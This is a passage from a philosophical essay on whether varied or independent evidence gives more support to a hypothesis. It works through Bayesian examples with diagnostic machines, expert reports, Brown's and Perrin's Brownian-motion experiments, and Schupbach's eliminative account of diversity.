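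If one machine tests for two markers, both results will be positive if the machine works and both markers are present, or if the machine is stuck on positive. The probability of two positives is therefore p²r + s for a patient with the disease and q²r + s for a patient without it. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The other ratios follow in the same way. (Claveau and Grenier write them the other way up.)

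With r = 0.7, α = 0.5, p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and a prior of 0.5, the results are:

| Two positive tests | Likelihood ratio | Value | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, one machine | (pr + s) / (qr + s) | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| One marker, two machines | (pr² + 2prs + s²) / (qr² + 2qrs + s²) | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Two markers, one machine | (p²r + s) / (q²r + s) | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Two markers, two machines | (pr + s)² / (qr + s)² | 7.2 | 0.88 |

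The thesis holds here. Using two markers and using two machines each increase the support, by amounts that happen to be almost equal, and doing both increases it most. Two markers on two machines is the only arrangement of the four that satisfies Stegenga and Menon's condition (CPI), so its ratio is the single-test ratio of 2.7 multiplied by itself.

Claveau and Grenier prove that using two fully separate machines always gives more support than using one, whether the tests are for one marker or two. They also prove that testing two markers on two machines always gives more support than testing one marker twice on one machine. But testing two markers instead of one, without changing the machines, can give less support.

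### Two rare markers on one machine

Now suppose the machine has a 5/6 chance of working, and a faulty machine is still equally likely to be stuck on positive or negative. The markers are rarer, each present in 30 percent of people with the disease and 1 percent of people without it.

Two positive tests for the same marker on this machine have a likelihood ratio of 3.6, compared with only 1.9 for two positive tests for different markers. The table shows how often each combination of causes would produce two positives.

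| | Disease, working machine | Disease, stuck machine | No disease, working machine | No disease, stuck machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, tested twice | 25.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 |
| Two markers | 7.5% | 8.3% | 0.01% | 8.3% | 1.9 |

Only 9 percent of people with the disease have both markers. A machine stuck on positive would give two positives whether or not the markers were present, so it becomes the better explanation of that result. The probability that the machine is stuck rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first positive and to 69 percent after the second. The probability of the disease rises from 50 percent to 78 percent and then falls to 65 percent. The second positive would support H by itself, but after the first it counts against H, as with the dyssynergistic clues in the murder case.

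The failure can occur even when the source probably works, as this machine does. It can also occur without a fixed bias. If faulty machines randomize instead, the ratios for the same machine are 5.8 for one marker and 2.8 for two. Bovens and Hartmann had already found that a second positive from the same instrument could lower the probability of H if it concerned a different consequence of H.

In Claveau and Grenier's model, testing for two markers on one machine gives more support than testing for one marker twice exactly when

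r × p × q > s × (1 − p − q).

More independence always means more support if p + q is at least 1. The thesis can therefore fail only if people with the disease lack the marker more often than people without the disease have it. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which this pattern was more common than the reverse.

### One strong sign or two weak ones

Using two machines makes a stuck machine a much less likely explanation of both results. With the rare markers, two positives from separate machines have a ratio of 16.8 for one marker and 13.2 for two markers. Both ratios are far higher than any the single machine can provide, but testing one marker still gives stronger support than testing two.

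This time the reason is that the marker is 30 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so it is worth confirming that the marker is present. If both machines detect the same marker, that is fairly strong evidence that it is there. If they test for different markers, each result depends on a single machine, so the evidence that each marker is present is weaker.

Testing for a single marker loses its advantage as more machines return positives, because the ratio cannot exceed 0.3/0.01 = 30 however many machines confirm the marker. More brain scans likewise could not raise the ratio for fear above a fixed limit. With positives from three separate machines, the ratio is 28 if they all test for the same marker and 48 if each tests for a different one.

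The results for two markers on two machines satisfy CPI. This guarantees that the second positive raises the probability of the disease, but the increase may be no larger than a less independent result would have produced.

### Results already in hand, and tests still to choose

The doctor with one machine has no reason to repeat the first test instead of looking for the second rare marker. If the bias is fixed, repeating the test is certain to give the same result, so the doctor would learn nothing from it.

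The test for the second marker, by contrast, is informative whatever the result. After one positive, the second test has a 57 percent chance of also being positive, which would lower the probability of the disease from 0.78 to 0.65, and a 43 percent chance of being negative, which would *raise* it to 0.95. A negative result shows that the machine is not stuck on positive, so the first marker must be present, and its presence is stronger evidence for the disease than the second marker's absence is against it.

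Two positive results are therefore weaker evidence when they concern different markers, but looking for a different marker is still the better next test. The variety-of-evidence thesis, as these models define it, compares sets of positive results already obtained. Someone choosing the next test also has to consider what a negative result would show.

### How often does the thesis fail?

Claveau and Grenier calculate that with one machine, testing for one marker is better than testing for two in 28 percent of the range of possible values for r, α, p and q. With two machines, the figure is 18 percent. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, since nothing suggests that every combination of values is equally common in practice.

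Moving from partial to full independence can also reduce support, even when the sources are very likely to be reliable. Suppose that two machines test for different markers, each present in 30 percent of people with the disease and 5 percent of people without it. Each machine has a 90 percent chance of working, and a faulty one has a 10 percent chance of being stuck on positive. If the machines always fail together and in the same way, two positives have a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The ratio is 27.8 if they are nine tenths of the way to full independence on Claveau's scale, but it drops to 25.9 at full independence. Full independence makes it more likely that one machine works while the other is stuck on positive, in which case they can give two positives when only one marker is present.

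This rules out Claveau's earlier suggestion that the thesis might hold for reasonably trustworthy sources. Claveau and Grenier estimate that a slight increase in the independence of the sources reduces support in up to 12 percent of the range, and a slight increase in the independence of the consequences reduces it in about 28 percent. These estimates are less secure than the other results because the formula for intermediate degrees of independence can produce impossible values. For the two machines just described, it gives one combination of faults a probability of about −0.4 percent at the halfway point. The estimates may therefore include some cases that could not exist.

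Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. That seems right for partial independence and for separate consequences. Fully separate sources did better than a fully shared one in every version of their model, so the advice to find a source with different faults is better supported than the advice to test a different consequence.

### When one source has seen the other's report

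Sources can also depend on each other because they communicate. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, describe two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether a plane crash was sabotage. Each is wrong 20 percent of the time when working alone. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, Bailey's error rate falls to 10 percent when Campbell is right and rises to 40 percent when Campbell is wrong. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of sabotage is then:

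| What we know | Bailey read Campbell's report | They worked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both report sabotage | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Independence is better when the experts agree, but worse when only Bailey's conclusion is available or when the experts disagree. Reading the report reduces Bailey's overall error rate from 20 to 16 percent, so Bailey's conclusion is more reliable by itself. And if Bailey reports sabotage after reading that there was none, Campbell is more likely to be wrong than Bailey, because Bailey rarely errs after reading a correct report. These advantages depend on how well Bailey uses the report. If a wrong report tripled Bailey's error rate instead of doubling it, Bailey alone would be no more accurate than before.

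Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people which arrangement gave more support for sabotage, and compared each answer with the one implied by that person's own estimates of Bailey's error rates. By this standard, 46 percent of answers were correct when the experts agreed, 36 percent when they disagreed, and 34 percent when only Bailey had reported. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33 percent. People tended to prefer independence even when their own estimates implied that dependence gave more support.

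Arguments from several methods matter most when the methods agree, and in that case dependence between the methods usually weakens the support they provide. *The problem of dependency* (2025) considers two friends who both say that there will be a storm. If they relied on different weather forecasts, their agreement raises the probability of a storm from 0.50 to 0.82. If they relied on the same forecast, the probability rises to only 0.76. Their agreement makes it more certain that the shared forecast predicted a storm, but that forecast may be wrong.

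Support can fall quickly as dependence increases. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates that three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if they have no dependence, 1.7 if their dependence is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1.3 if it is 0.6. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) studies process tracing, in which social scientists test explanations of a case against many separate observations. In its main example, the evidence favors one hypothesis over another by a factor of 20.7 if the observations are independent, 13.8 if the correlation among them is only 0.02, and 2.2 if it is 0.30.

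## Schupbach's objection to probabilistic definitions, and the replies

Even where independence increases support, scientists may not be looking for it when they vary their experiments. Schupbach argues this from a famous series of experiments that physicists cite together as diverse, although the experiments don't meet any probabilistic definition of independence.

According to Schupbach, an account of diversity should fit the cases in which scientists actually argue from agreement, and should explain when and why those arguments support their conclusions. Schupbach accepts that the probabilistic definitions describe real kinds of diversity, but denies that any of them describes the kind these arguments rely on.

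### Pollen, window glass and the Sphinx

In June 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was trying to find out how pollen fertilizes plants. According to *What Brown saw and you can too* (2010), he began with the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* because its pollen contained oblong particles that looked easy to follow. The particles were six to eight thousandths of a millimeter long. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) points out that Brown watched these particles, not whole pollen grains. Many of them moved in water. In *A brief account of microscopical observations*, Brown concluded that the motion came neither from currents in the water nor from evaporation, but "belonged to the particle itself".

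Brown found the same motion in the pollen of many other plants, including specimens that had been dry for a century. For a time the motion seemed peculiar to pollen, and he tried to use it to identify the male organs of mosses. But crushed moss leaves also released moving particles, so he gave up that test and supposed that the particles were the basic units of all living matter. Petrified wood made him doubt this idea too, and he saw the same motion in particles from crushed window glass, granite, volcanic ash, meteorites, several metals and a fragment of the Sphinx. In a later supplement, *Remarks on Active Molecules*, Brown denied having said that the particles were alive.

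Later physicists traced the motion to the fluid. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, gives much of the credit to the French physicist Gouy, who ruled out one outside cause after another in 1888. The motion was as strong at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so traffic vibrations did not cause it. It continued after the liquid had had ample time to reach an even temperature, which counted against convection. Gouy also cut the light a thousandfold and changed its color, but this did not affect the motion. Perrin concluded that the molecules of the fluid are always moving and jostle the particles. This is hypothesis H in Schupbach's example.

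### Diverse experiments that share most of their set-up

These experiments had a great deal in common. Brown put one substance after another in water and used the same lens throughout, although he often also used stronger ones to examine small details. Schupbach uses a different pair of experiments against each definition.

Schupbach argues against unconditional independence by comparing dust in water with dust in ethanol. Only the liquid differs, so someone who has seen the motion in water should be more confident of seeing it in ethanol. This is the least damaging of the three counterexamples, because even the pair of methods that really is independent fails unconditional independence.

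Schupbach argues against reliability independence by comparing an experiment on pollen in water with one on mineral powder in water. Either experiment could mislead physicists about molecules if the particles moved because of the liquid, the surroundings or the way they were suspended. Anyone who learned that one experiment was misleading for such a reason should trust the other much less.

The third pair, *Clarkia* pollen and other pollens, counts against confirmational independence. Seeing the first pollen move may support H strongly, but seeing another move after several others adds much less. H does not screen off the results from each other either. Suppose H is false and a vital force in living matter moves the particles. Seeing several pollens move then makes it more likely that all pollens have this force, and therefore that the next one will move.

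Schupbach finds the same pattern in mathematical models of predators and prey. According to the Volterra principle, a poison that kills both, such as a general pesticide, will increase the number of prey relative to predators. Biologists defend the principle by showing that it holds in many models, some of which differ in only one assumption, such as whether prey can hide. Two such models share all their other unrealistic assumptions, so they could easily be wrong for the same reason. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, likewise argues that a 2010 defense of agreement among models by Kuorikoski, Marchionni and Aki Lehtinen relies on an unfeasible kind of probabilistic independence.

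One could respond that the experiments only need to be *partly* independent, which is all that Wimsatt asked for. Schupbach answers that some of them are not even close to independent. There is also no clear reason to think that less dependent experiments would have served Perrin better. The experiments with mineral powders showed that the motion does not need organic matter, even though they used the same water and lens as the experiments with pollen.

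A small example gives this answer some support. Suppose that H predicts motion in every experiment, and that if H is false there are four equally likely possibilities:

- the shape of *Clarkia*'s particles causes the motion
- a vital force in organic matter causes it
- the way of suspending the particles causes it
- nothing makes the particles move.

If H is false, *Clarkia* pollen moves with probability 0.75, another pollen with probability 0.50 and powdered stone with probability 0.25. On the same assumption, Wayne's measure of similarity is 1.33 both for *Clarkia* with the other pollen and for *Clarkia* with stone, so the two pairs are equally far from independence by this measure. But the likelihood ratio is 2 for the two pollens and 4 for *Clarkia* and stone.

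The example is not decisive, because the ordinary correlation coefficient gives a different ranking. If H is false, the correlation is 0.58 for the two pollens and 0.33 for *Clarkia* and stone, so the more useful pair is also the more independent one. Anyone relying on partial independence would have to say which measure is right and why.

### When not-H contains several rivals

Like the harmless virus in the example of the two blood tests, the vital force prevents screening off because it is only one of several ways for H to be false. The problem can arise even if no rival always makes both methods give the wrong result.

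Take the honest pair of methods again, each of which gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Now suppose that the 0.2 is an average over two equally likely rivals. Under the first rival each method gives a positive with probability 0.35, and under the second with probability 0.05. The methods' errors are independent under either rival. If H is false, the probability of two positives is then

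(0.35² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.0625,

instead of 0.2² = 0.04. The likelihood ratio of two positives falls from 16 to 0.64/0.0625, or about 10.

The two methods have no physical connection. But if H is false, a positive from the first method raises the probability of the first rival from 0.50 to 0.875, which raises the second method's chance of a positive from 0.20 to 0.31. The effect grows as more methods of the same kind agree. Ten positives would have a likelihood ratio of about 7,800, compared with more than a million if H screened the methods off from one another.

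Computer scientists met this problem in the 1980s while building expert systems that combined evidence by fixed rules. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), which dates from 1986, describes not-H as a "mixture" of hypotheses and illustrates this with three urns. Someone draws balls from one urn, putting each back before drawing the next. The draws are independent if we know which urn it is, but if we know only that it is not the first, a black ball is a clue to which of the other two it is, and therefore to the color of the next ball.

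*Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013), a paper from 1985, proves a stronger result. Suppose that exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, and that the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation. Then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. Stegenga and Menon's condition (CPI) can still be met, because it concerns only H and not-H. But two results that satisfy CPI for H cannot also be independent given every rival and given every rival's negation.

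A mixture of rivals weakens agreement only when the same rivals tend to make both methods give false positives. Throughout the table, the first method gives a positive with probability 0.35 under the first rival and 0.05 under the second, while the second method's probabilities vary.

| Second method's chance of a positive under each rival | Chance of two positives if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
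|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.05 | 0.0625 | 10.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.0400 | 16.0 | 0.94 |
| 0.05, 0.35 | 0.0175 | 36.6 | 0.97 |

Only the middle row satisfies CPI. The last row does better than the middle one because each method is good at ruling out the rival hypothesis under which the other more often gives a false positive. A scientist should prefer that pair to the independent one, which suggests that Schupbach is right to doubt that independence is the goal.

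### Stegenga and Menon's reply

Stegenga and Menon read Schupbach as arguing that their fourth condition, independence given not-H, is insufficient as an account of independence. They reply that they never relied on it alone, since their four conditions are sufficient only together.

This reply does not answer the objection. Schupbach claims that the pollen experiments do not *satisfy* the fourth condition, and if they fail any one of the four conditions, they fail CPI.

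Stegenga and Menon's claim that CPI is a good account of one form of independent evidence is easier to defend. The Brownian case does not contradict their proof that CPI is sufficient for added support, and the proof does not require CPI to be necessary. But on this defense, CPI does not explain why Perrin's experiments were good evidence.

Requiring independence given H and given each rival separately could repair CPI, and would also solve a problem with ordinary measurement. Suppose two surveyors measure a hill by methods with unrelated errors, and H is the hypothesis that the hill is 500 meters high. If H is false, a first measurement of 510 meters still makes a second measurement near 510 more likely, because both methods respond to the hill's real height. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account avoids this problem because it conditions on the true value rather than on whether a particular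 value is correct.

However, the repaired condition is too easy to satisfy. If we describe the rivals in enough detail, the results are normally independent given each one. For instance, if the method of suspending the particles causes the motion, both pollen and stone are certain to move, and two certain results are trivially independent. All three rows of the table meet the repaired condition, although their likelihood ratios range from 10 to 37. The difference in support comes entirely from how often each rival would produce each result.

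### Kuorikoski and Marchionni's reply

Kuorikoski and Marchionni think that Schupbach's objection is important but less serious for inferences from data to phenomena. Researchers need to consider only plausible confounders, the common causes that could mimic the phenomenon, not every logically possible way H could be false.

The more methods researchers use, the less probable a confounder has to be before it matters. Suppose that, if H is false, there is a 1 percent chance that some confounder is present and makes every method come back positive. Otherwise the methods' errors are independent, and each method's overall rate of false positives is still 20 percent. Two positives then have a likelihood ratio of 13.8 instead of 16, a small loss that researchers might reasonably ignore. They could not ignore the loss with five positives, which have a ratio of 32 instead of 1,024.

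The restriction to plausible confounders doesn't remove the pollen example, because Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that a vital force could have produced motion that looked like the effect of molecular collisions. They reply that the example is not a typical case of triangulation. Changing the pollen only controls for errors connected with the kind of particle, whereas triangulation uses methods that differ in as many relevant causal respects as possible, to control for errors that nobody has yet identified. Perrin's many ways of determining Avogadro's number are a better example.

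They call the pollen strategy piecemeal elimination, and see an advantage in it when results disagree. If the motion had stopped when Brown replaced pollen with glass, the kind of particle would have been the obvious explanation. But if measurements based on the blue of the sky and on the motion of particles in a fluid gave different values for Avogadro's number, the error could lie almost anywhere in either procedure.

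Kuorikoski and Marchionni conclude that the two strategies are compatible, since triangulation also eliminates explanations, namely the errors and biases of particular methods. They also claim that full confirmational independence rules out every alternative cause of the agreement. This claim is too strong, because full independence can rule out a shared cause, but two separate errors may still coincide. For example, the honest pair is fully independent and still gives two false positives 4 percent of the time when H is false. They leave open whether independence and elimination measure the same gain in support.

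### Describing practice or justifying it

Part of the dispute comes from a difference in aims. Kuorikoski and Marchionni distinguish between seeking a general logic behind all successful arguments from agreement and saying what one kind of argument needs in order to succeed. Schupbach is attempting the first, and they are attempting the second. A definition might not cover everything scientists call diverse and still correctly identify a kind of agreement that is strong evidence.

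Schupbach's counterexamples succeed as objections to a general description, because they show that no single probabilistic definition covers all the standard cases. But they come from the Brownian experiments and from mathematical models. Schupbach does not show that the measurements of Avogadro's number, which he also counts as a standard case, fail to be independent.

The history also fits Schupbach's account a little less neatly than he suggests. He says Brown turned to other plants and found that the motion did not depend on the unusual particles of *Clarkia*. But the reason Brown gave for examining so many plants was a puzzle about fertilization: the large particles became fewer before the pollen could have reached the female part of the flower. The pattern of raising and eliminating explanations fits Gouy's experiments, and Perrin's use of them, better than Brown's first steps. Models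 raise a further difficulty for Schupbach's account, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines its limits there.

Schupbach also disagrees with Kuorikoski and Marchionni about what makes evidence good. He sees no clear reason to think that Perrin's experiments would have been better evidence if they had depended less on one another. On Kuorikoski and Marchionni's view, less dependence would at least have given more protection against unknown errors. An unimagined fault in watching particles through a microscope could have affected the whole series, even though Perrin wrote that, after Gouy, "no other cause of the movement could be imagined".

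Besides eliminating alternative explanations, Perrin calculated Avogadro's number from how particles were distributed in a liquid. If the particles behave like very large molecules, they should thin out with height as air does on a mountain, only over a much shorter distance. Perrin measured how quickly they thinned out and compared the resulting value of Avogadro's number with values from methods that did not involve watching particles.

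## Schupbach's explanatory account

On Schupbach's own account, if the results so far fit two explanations equally well, a researcher needs another experiment whose result would depend on which explanation is right. Its method may resemble the earlier ones in every other respect.

Schupbach calls a method *explanatorily discriminating* between a target hypothesis H and a rival H′ if H would explain well why the method gave the result, and H′ would explain well why the method failed to give it. Methods are diverse, relative to H and its rivals, to the extent that their results can be ordered so that each discriminates between H and some rival that the earlier results did not rule out.

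Suppose many guests fall ill after a wedding at a hotel. H is the hypothesis that the tap water made them ill, and H′ is the hypothesis that the oysters did. A doctor interviews the guests at two tables, all of whom drank the water and ate the oysters, and finds that most were ill. Interviewing another table of guests who had both would not help the doctor decide between H and H′. The doctor should instead interview guests who drank the water but did not eat the oysters. The method would be the same, but if these guests were ill too, the oysters would be a poor explanation.

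### Horwich's version of the idea

Schupbach's precursor is the eliminative account that Paul Horwich gave in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). On that account, diverse evidence tends to eliminate many of the most plausible rivals to a hypothesis. Horwich assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true and that H entails the evidence. For a more diverse body of evidence D and a narrower one N, Bayes' theorem then gives

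P(H | D) / P(H | N) = P(N) / P(D).

Since H makes both bodies of evidence certain, D can be less probable than N only because the rivals give it a lower probability. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each. If both rivals give N a probability of 0.9 and D a probability of 0.2, N raises the probability of H to 0.43 and D raises it to 0.77.

Schupbach finds these assumptions too restrictive. A hypothesis need not entail the results, more than one explanation may be true, and researchers can rarely list every possibility. Horwich also compares two finished bodies of evidence, but a researcher usually wants to know what one more result would add.

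Fitelson defended Horwich's account against Wayne, whose reconstruction of it he considered uncharitable. But Fitelson also complained that the account describes the effects of diverse evidence without explaining what makes evidence diverse.

This complaint matters because evidence that is diverse in other senses may not eliminate any rival hypotheses. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs cases in which more varied evidence supports H less. In one case, each body of evidence confines an unknown quantity to an interval, and the more varied body has more spread-out measurements. H makes both bodies of evidence equally probable, but its three rivals make the more varied one much more probable than the less varied one. If all four hypotheses start at 0.25, the less varied evidence raises H to 0.76, while the more varied evidence raises it only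 to 0.27.

Schupbach avoids such cases by defining diversity in terms of the rival hypotheses. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether methods are diverse by looking at the methods alone.

### Five conditions for a useful result

Schupbach sets out five conditions under which a new result adds support. E stands for all past results together and Rn for the new one.

1. **Past detections.** Earlier methods have already given the result.
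2. **Success.** H explains E, but so does H′.
3. **Competition.** H and H′ compete as explanations of E.
4. **Discrimination.** Given E, H would strongly explain the new method's giving the result, and H′ would strongly explain its not giving it.
5. **New detection.** The new method gives the result.

To make "explain" precise, Schupbach uses a measure that he and Jan Sprenger proposed in 2011. The explanatory power of a hypothesis h over a fact e is

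[P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)].

Explanatory power ranges from −1, if h guarantees that e is false, to 1, if h guarantees e, and is 0 if h makes no difference to e. In the five conditions, a hypothesis explains a result if its power is above 0, and strongly explains it if its power is close to 1. Schupbach notes that the argument also works with the other leading measures, and that this measure closely matched people's intuitive judgments in an experiment.

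The measure is positive whenever h makes e more probable, so a falling barometer has positive explanatory power over a storm even though it doesn't explain the storm. Schupbach and Sprenger intended the measure only to compare the strength of explanations, so this is not a mistake in the formula, but we have to decide by other means whether h is an explanation at all.

Hypotheses H and H′ can compete to explain E in two ways. They may be mutually exclusive, so that P(H & H′) = 0, or they may be compatible, but accepting H′ leaves H with no explanatory power over E. Schupbach is concerned with what it is reasonable to accept, so two hypotheses do not compete if their only conflict is an inconsistency too subtle for anyone to notice.

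### Why H gains

Suppose that only one thing made the wedding guests ill, so H and H′ cannot both be true. The *catch-all* hypothesis, C, is that neither is true. The table shows how the probabilities change when the doctor finds that guests who skipped the oysters were also ill.

| | H: the water | H′: the oysters | C: something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
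| Chance of the past results | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the past results | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Chance of the new result, given the past ones | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the new result | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The past results slightly raised the probabilities of H and H′ and lowered that of C, but did not favor H or H′ over the other. H and H′ each have an explanatory power of 0.43 over those results. H has a power of 0.93 over the new result, and H′ has a power of 0.85 over its absence, so the discrimination condition roughly holds. The new result lowers the probability of H′ by about 0.50, and nearly all of that probability shifts to H.

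Schupbach derives the gain in general for a perfectly discriminating method, which is certain to give the result if H is true and certain not to if H′ is. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E & Rn) / P(H | E) = [P(H)P(E | H) + P(H′)P(E | H′) + P(C)P(E | C)] / [P(H)P(E | H) + P(C)P(E & Rn | C)].

The denominator no longer has a term for H′. Its term for C is no larger than the one in the numerator, because E and Rn together are never more probable than E alone. The numerator is therefore larger than the denominator by at least P(H′)P(E | H′), so the probability of H must rise. In the wedding example the ratio would be 0.78/0.30 = 2.6, which would raise the probability of H to 0.90 instead of 0.83.

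The product P(H′)P(E | H′) combines how plausible the rival was at the start with how well it fitted the past results. Eliminating the rival therefore helps H more when this product is larger. In the next table, the prior probability of H′ varies, H and C share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before, and all the other numbers stay the same.

| Prior of H′ | H after the past results | H after the new result | Increase |
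|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 5.4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 2.4 times |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.2 times |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.1 times |

Now suppose a laboratory analyzes samples from the sick guests and confirms that they had food poisoning. If this result had a probability of 0.9 under each of H, H′ and C, the probability of H would stay at 0.83. The analysis has almost nothing in common with an interview, so the two methods are about as ontically independent as methods can be, but the analysis adds nothing to the case against the water.

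### When both explanations could be true

The water and the oysters might both have been contaminated. Suppose the doctor initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to the water being contaminated and 0.5 to the oysters being contaminated, and treats the two as independent. The past results have a probability of 0.9 if at least one was contaminated and 0.1 if neither was.

Given the past results, the probability that the water was contaminated (H) is 0.55. This is a weighted average of two probabilities. If the doctor knew that the oysters were contaminated (H′), the probability of H would be 0.40, because the oysters would already account for the illness. If the doctor knew that the oysters were safe, it would be 0.86. Schupbach argues that a discriminating result practically eliminates H′, which raises the probability of H from 0.55 to about 0.86, and that the result may also support H directly.

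The discrimination condition is hard to satisfy here. If both the oysters and the water were contaminated, guests who skipped the oysters would still get ill from the water, so contaminated oysters do not make it likely that these guests stayed well. More generally, if H makes a result almost certain and H′ makes it almost impossible, H and H′ are very unlikely to both be true. Schupbach's treatment of compatible hypotheses therefore applies only when past results have already made it very unlikely that both hold.

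H can become more probable even when this condition is not met. Suppose that guests who skipped the oysters would be ill with probability 0.95 if the water was contaminated and 0.05 if it was not. Their illness raises the probability that the water was contaminated to 0.96, but it lowers the probability that the oysters were contaminated by less, from 0.68 to 0.52. It nearly eliminates the hypothesis that the oysters were the *only* cause. This version of the rival is incompatible with H, so the simpler derivation applies.

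### Does discrimination have to be nearly certain?

Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that near-certain discrimination makes the account trivial, at least for models. A modeler who is almost sure of getting the same result after changing an assumption must already believe that the assumption hardly matters, so confirming this teaches them very little. But if they seriously suspect that the assumption produced the result, they can't be almost certain of the next result in advance.

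This objection seems to confuse two probabilities. Schupbach requires the new result to be almost certain *if H is true*, not overall. In the wedding example, the result has a probability of 0.95 if the water was to blame, but only 0.40 overall, because the doctor still thinks the oysters are the more likely cause.

Lehtinen is right that the requirement is often unrealistic. A biologist who believes that a pesticide helps prey relative to predators may still doubt that a particular simplified model will show it. But the probability of H rises whenever the new result is more probable if H is true than if it is false. If the new result had probability 0.6 under H, 0.4 under H′ and 0.5 under C, the probability of H would still rise from 0.35 to 0.44.

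Without near-certainty, a result that counts heavily against H′ may not raise the probability of H. Suppose that H, H′ and C have prior probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, and that a new result has probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.95 under them. The result lowers the probability of H′ to 0.02, but it also lowers that of H slightly, to 0.29, and only C becomes more probable.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

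The catch-all, C, makes the calculation complete, but the probability of any result given C is hard to estimate because C does not describe a particular explanation. The 0.50 in the wedding example was a guess. The final probability of H would be 0.92 if C made the new result impossible and 0.76 if C made it certain.

The past results raise the same difficulty. Suppose the true cause is something the doctor has never considered, such as a contaminated ice machine, and it predicts every result as well as the water does. If this cause has all of C's prior probability of 0.20, the probability of H can never rise above 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, however many other rivals the doctor eliminates. A doctor who left C out of the calculation would become almost certain of H.

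Schupbach's account directs researchers only to the faults they have listed, so Kuorikoski and Marchionni's advice to use methods with very different causes of error may help. But a very different method can still miss the unknown rival. For example, a laboratory analysis of the guests' samples would not distinguish contaminated water from contaminated ice.

Diversity also depends on which rival explanations researchers take seriously. The laboratory analysis did not help rule out the oysters, but it would be valuable if the doctor suspected that guests were faking illness to get a refund. Two doctors with different suspicions could therefore disagree about whether the same methods are diverse.

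This does not make the support for H arbitrary, because taking a rival out of C and listing it separately does not change the probability of H if the doctor keeps the same overall probabilities. It only shows which part of not-H a result counts against. In practice, though, naming a rival often leads people to change those probabilities, because they realize they had underestimated it.

### Is this still an account of independence?

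Schupbach presents elimination as an alternative to independence, but Lehtinen describes Schupbach's condition as a weak kind of independence, with some reason. If a rival explanation would make the earlier methods, but not the new one, give a misleading result, the new method is free of that source of error. So Schupbach's account requires something like separate errors, but only for one rival at a time.

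Two methods can therefore satisfy the account while sharing many other faults. The account also fits the 1944 case for DNA well. The tests with DNA-digesting enzymes distinguished between DNA and a trace of active protein better than most of the other analyses did, however much those analyses differed from one another.

How much independence matters may depend on how confident the researcher wants to be. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that agreement among models can raise confidence in a result without meeting any independence condition, but that high confidence requires showing that the result does not depend on any of the models' false assumptions. Likewise, in the wedding case, eliminating the oysters makes the water a more probable cause, but the doctor can be sure only after dealing with every other serious possibility.

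### Can the world explain what a model does?

Schupbach claims that the account applies to models as well as it does to experiments. A biologist who replaces one unrealistic assumption and gets the same result has ruled out the rival explanation that this assumption produced the result. Harris accepts the account for the experiments on Brownian motion but argues that it fails for a large class of models.

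Suppose several epidemic models all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease, and the hypothesis is that it will do so in reality. The intervention's real effect can't by itself explain the models' predictions, because each model's result comes from its own equations and assumptions. In an experiment, the real phenomenon can explain the result, as when molecules push the particles that physicists observe.

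Harris thinks the target hypothesis has to combine two claims, that the intervention works in reality and that the models are good enough, not merely by luck, to show whether it does. Similarly, someone's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working. The rival hypothesis might be that the first model's result depends on one of its unrealistic assumptions.

Even this combined hypothesis runs into difficulty when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world. Harris takes an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who had argued that Schupbach's account covers climate simulations. One simulation implies that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is above 2°C. A second simulation treats clouds differently and gives the same result. Harris considers three views a scientist might hold:

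- **The difference in clouds matters.** At most one simulation can then be adequate except by luck, so the hypothesis that both are adequate has a probability of zero.
- **The difference does not matter.** The simulations are then bound to agree, so no rival can predict that they will disagree.
- **The scientist does not know whether it matters.** Harris argues that this scientist is no better off, since the account fails in both of the other cases.

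Harris illustrates the first two views with a murder investigation. In room A, at most one person saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. In room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. Answers after the first therefore add no evidence in room B, but agreement among the people in room A is good evidence, even though at most one of them saw the murder.

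Suppose room A contains five people. Exactly one of them saw the murder and tells the truth, while the others guess at random among four equally likely suspects. If each person in turn names the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 0.25 to 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and finally 1, because each answer makes it more likely that the witness has spoken. Harris concludes that agreement can be valuable even if no single explanation accounts for all of it.

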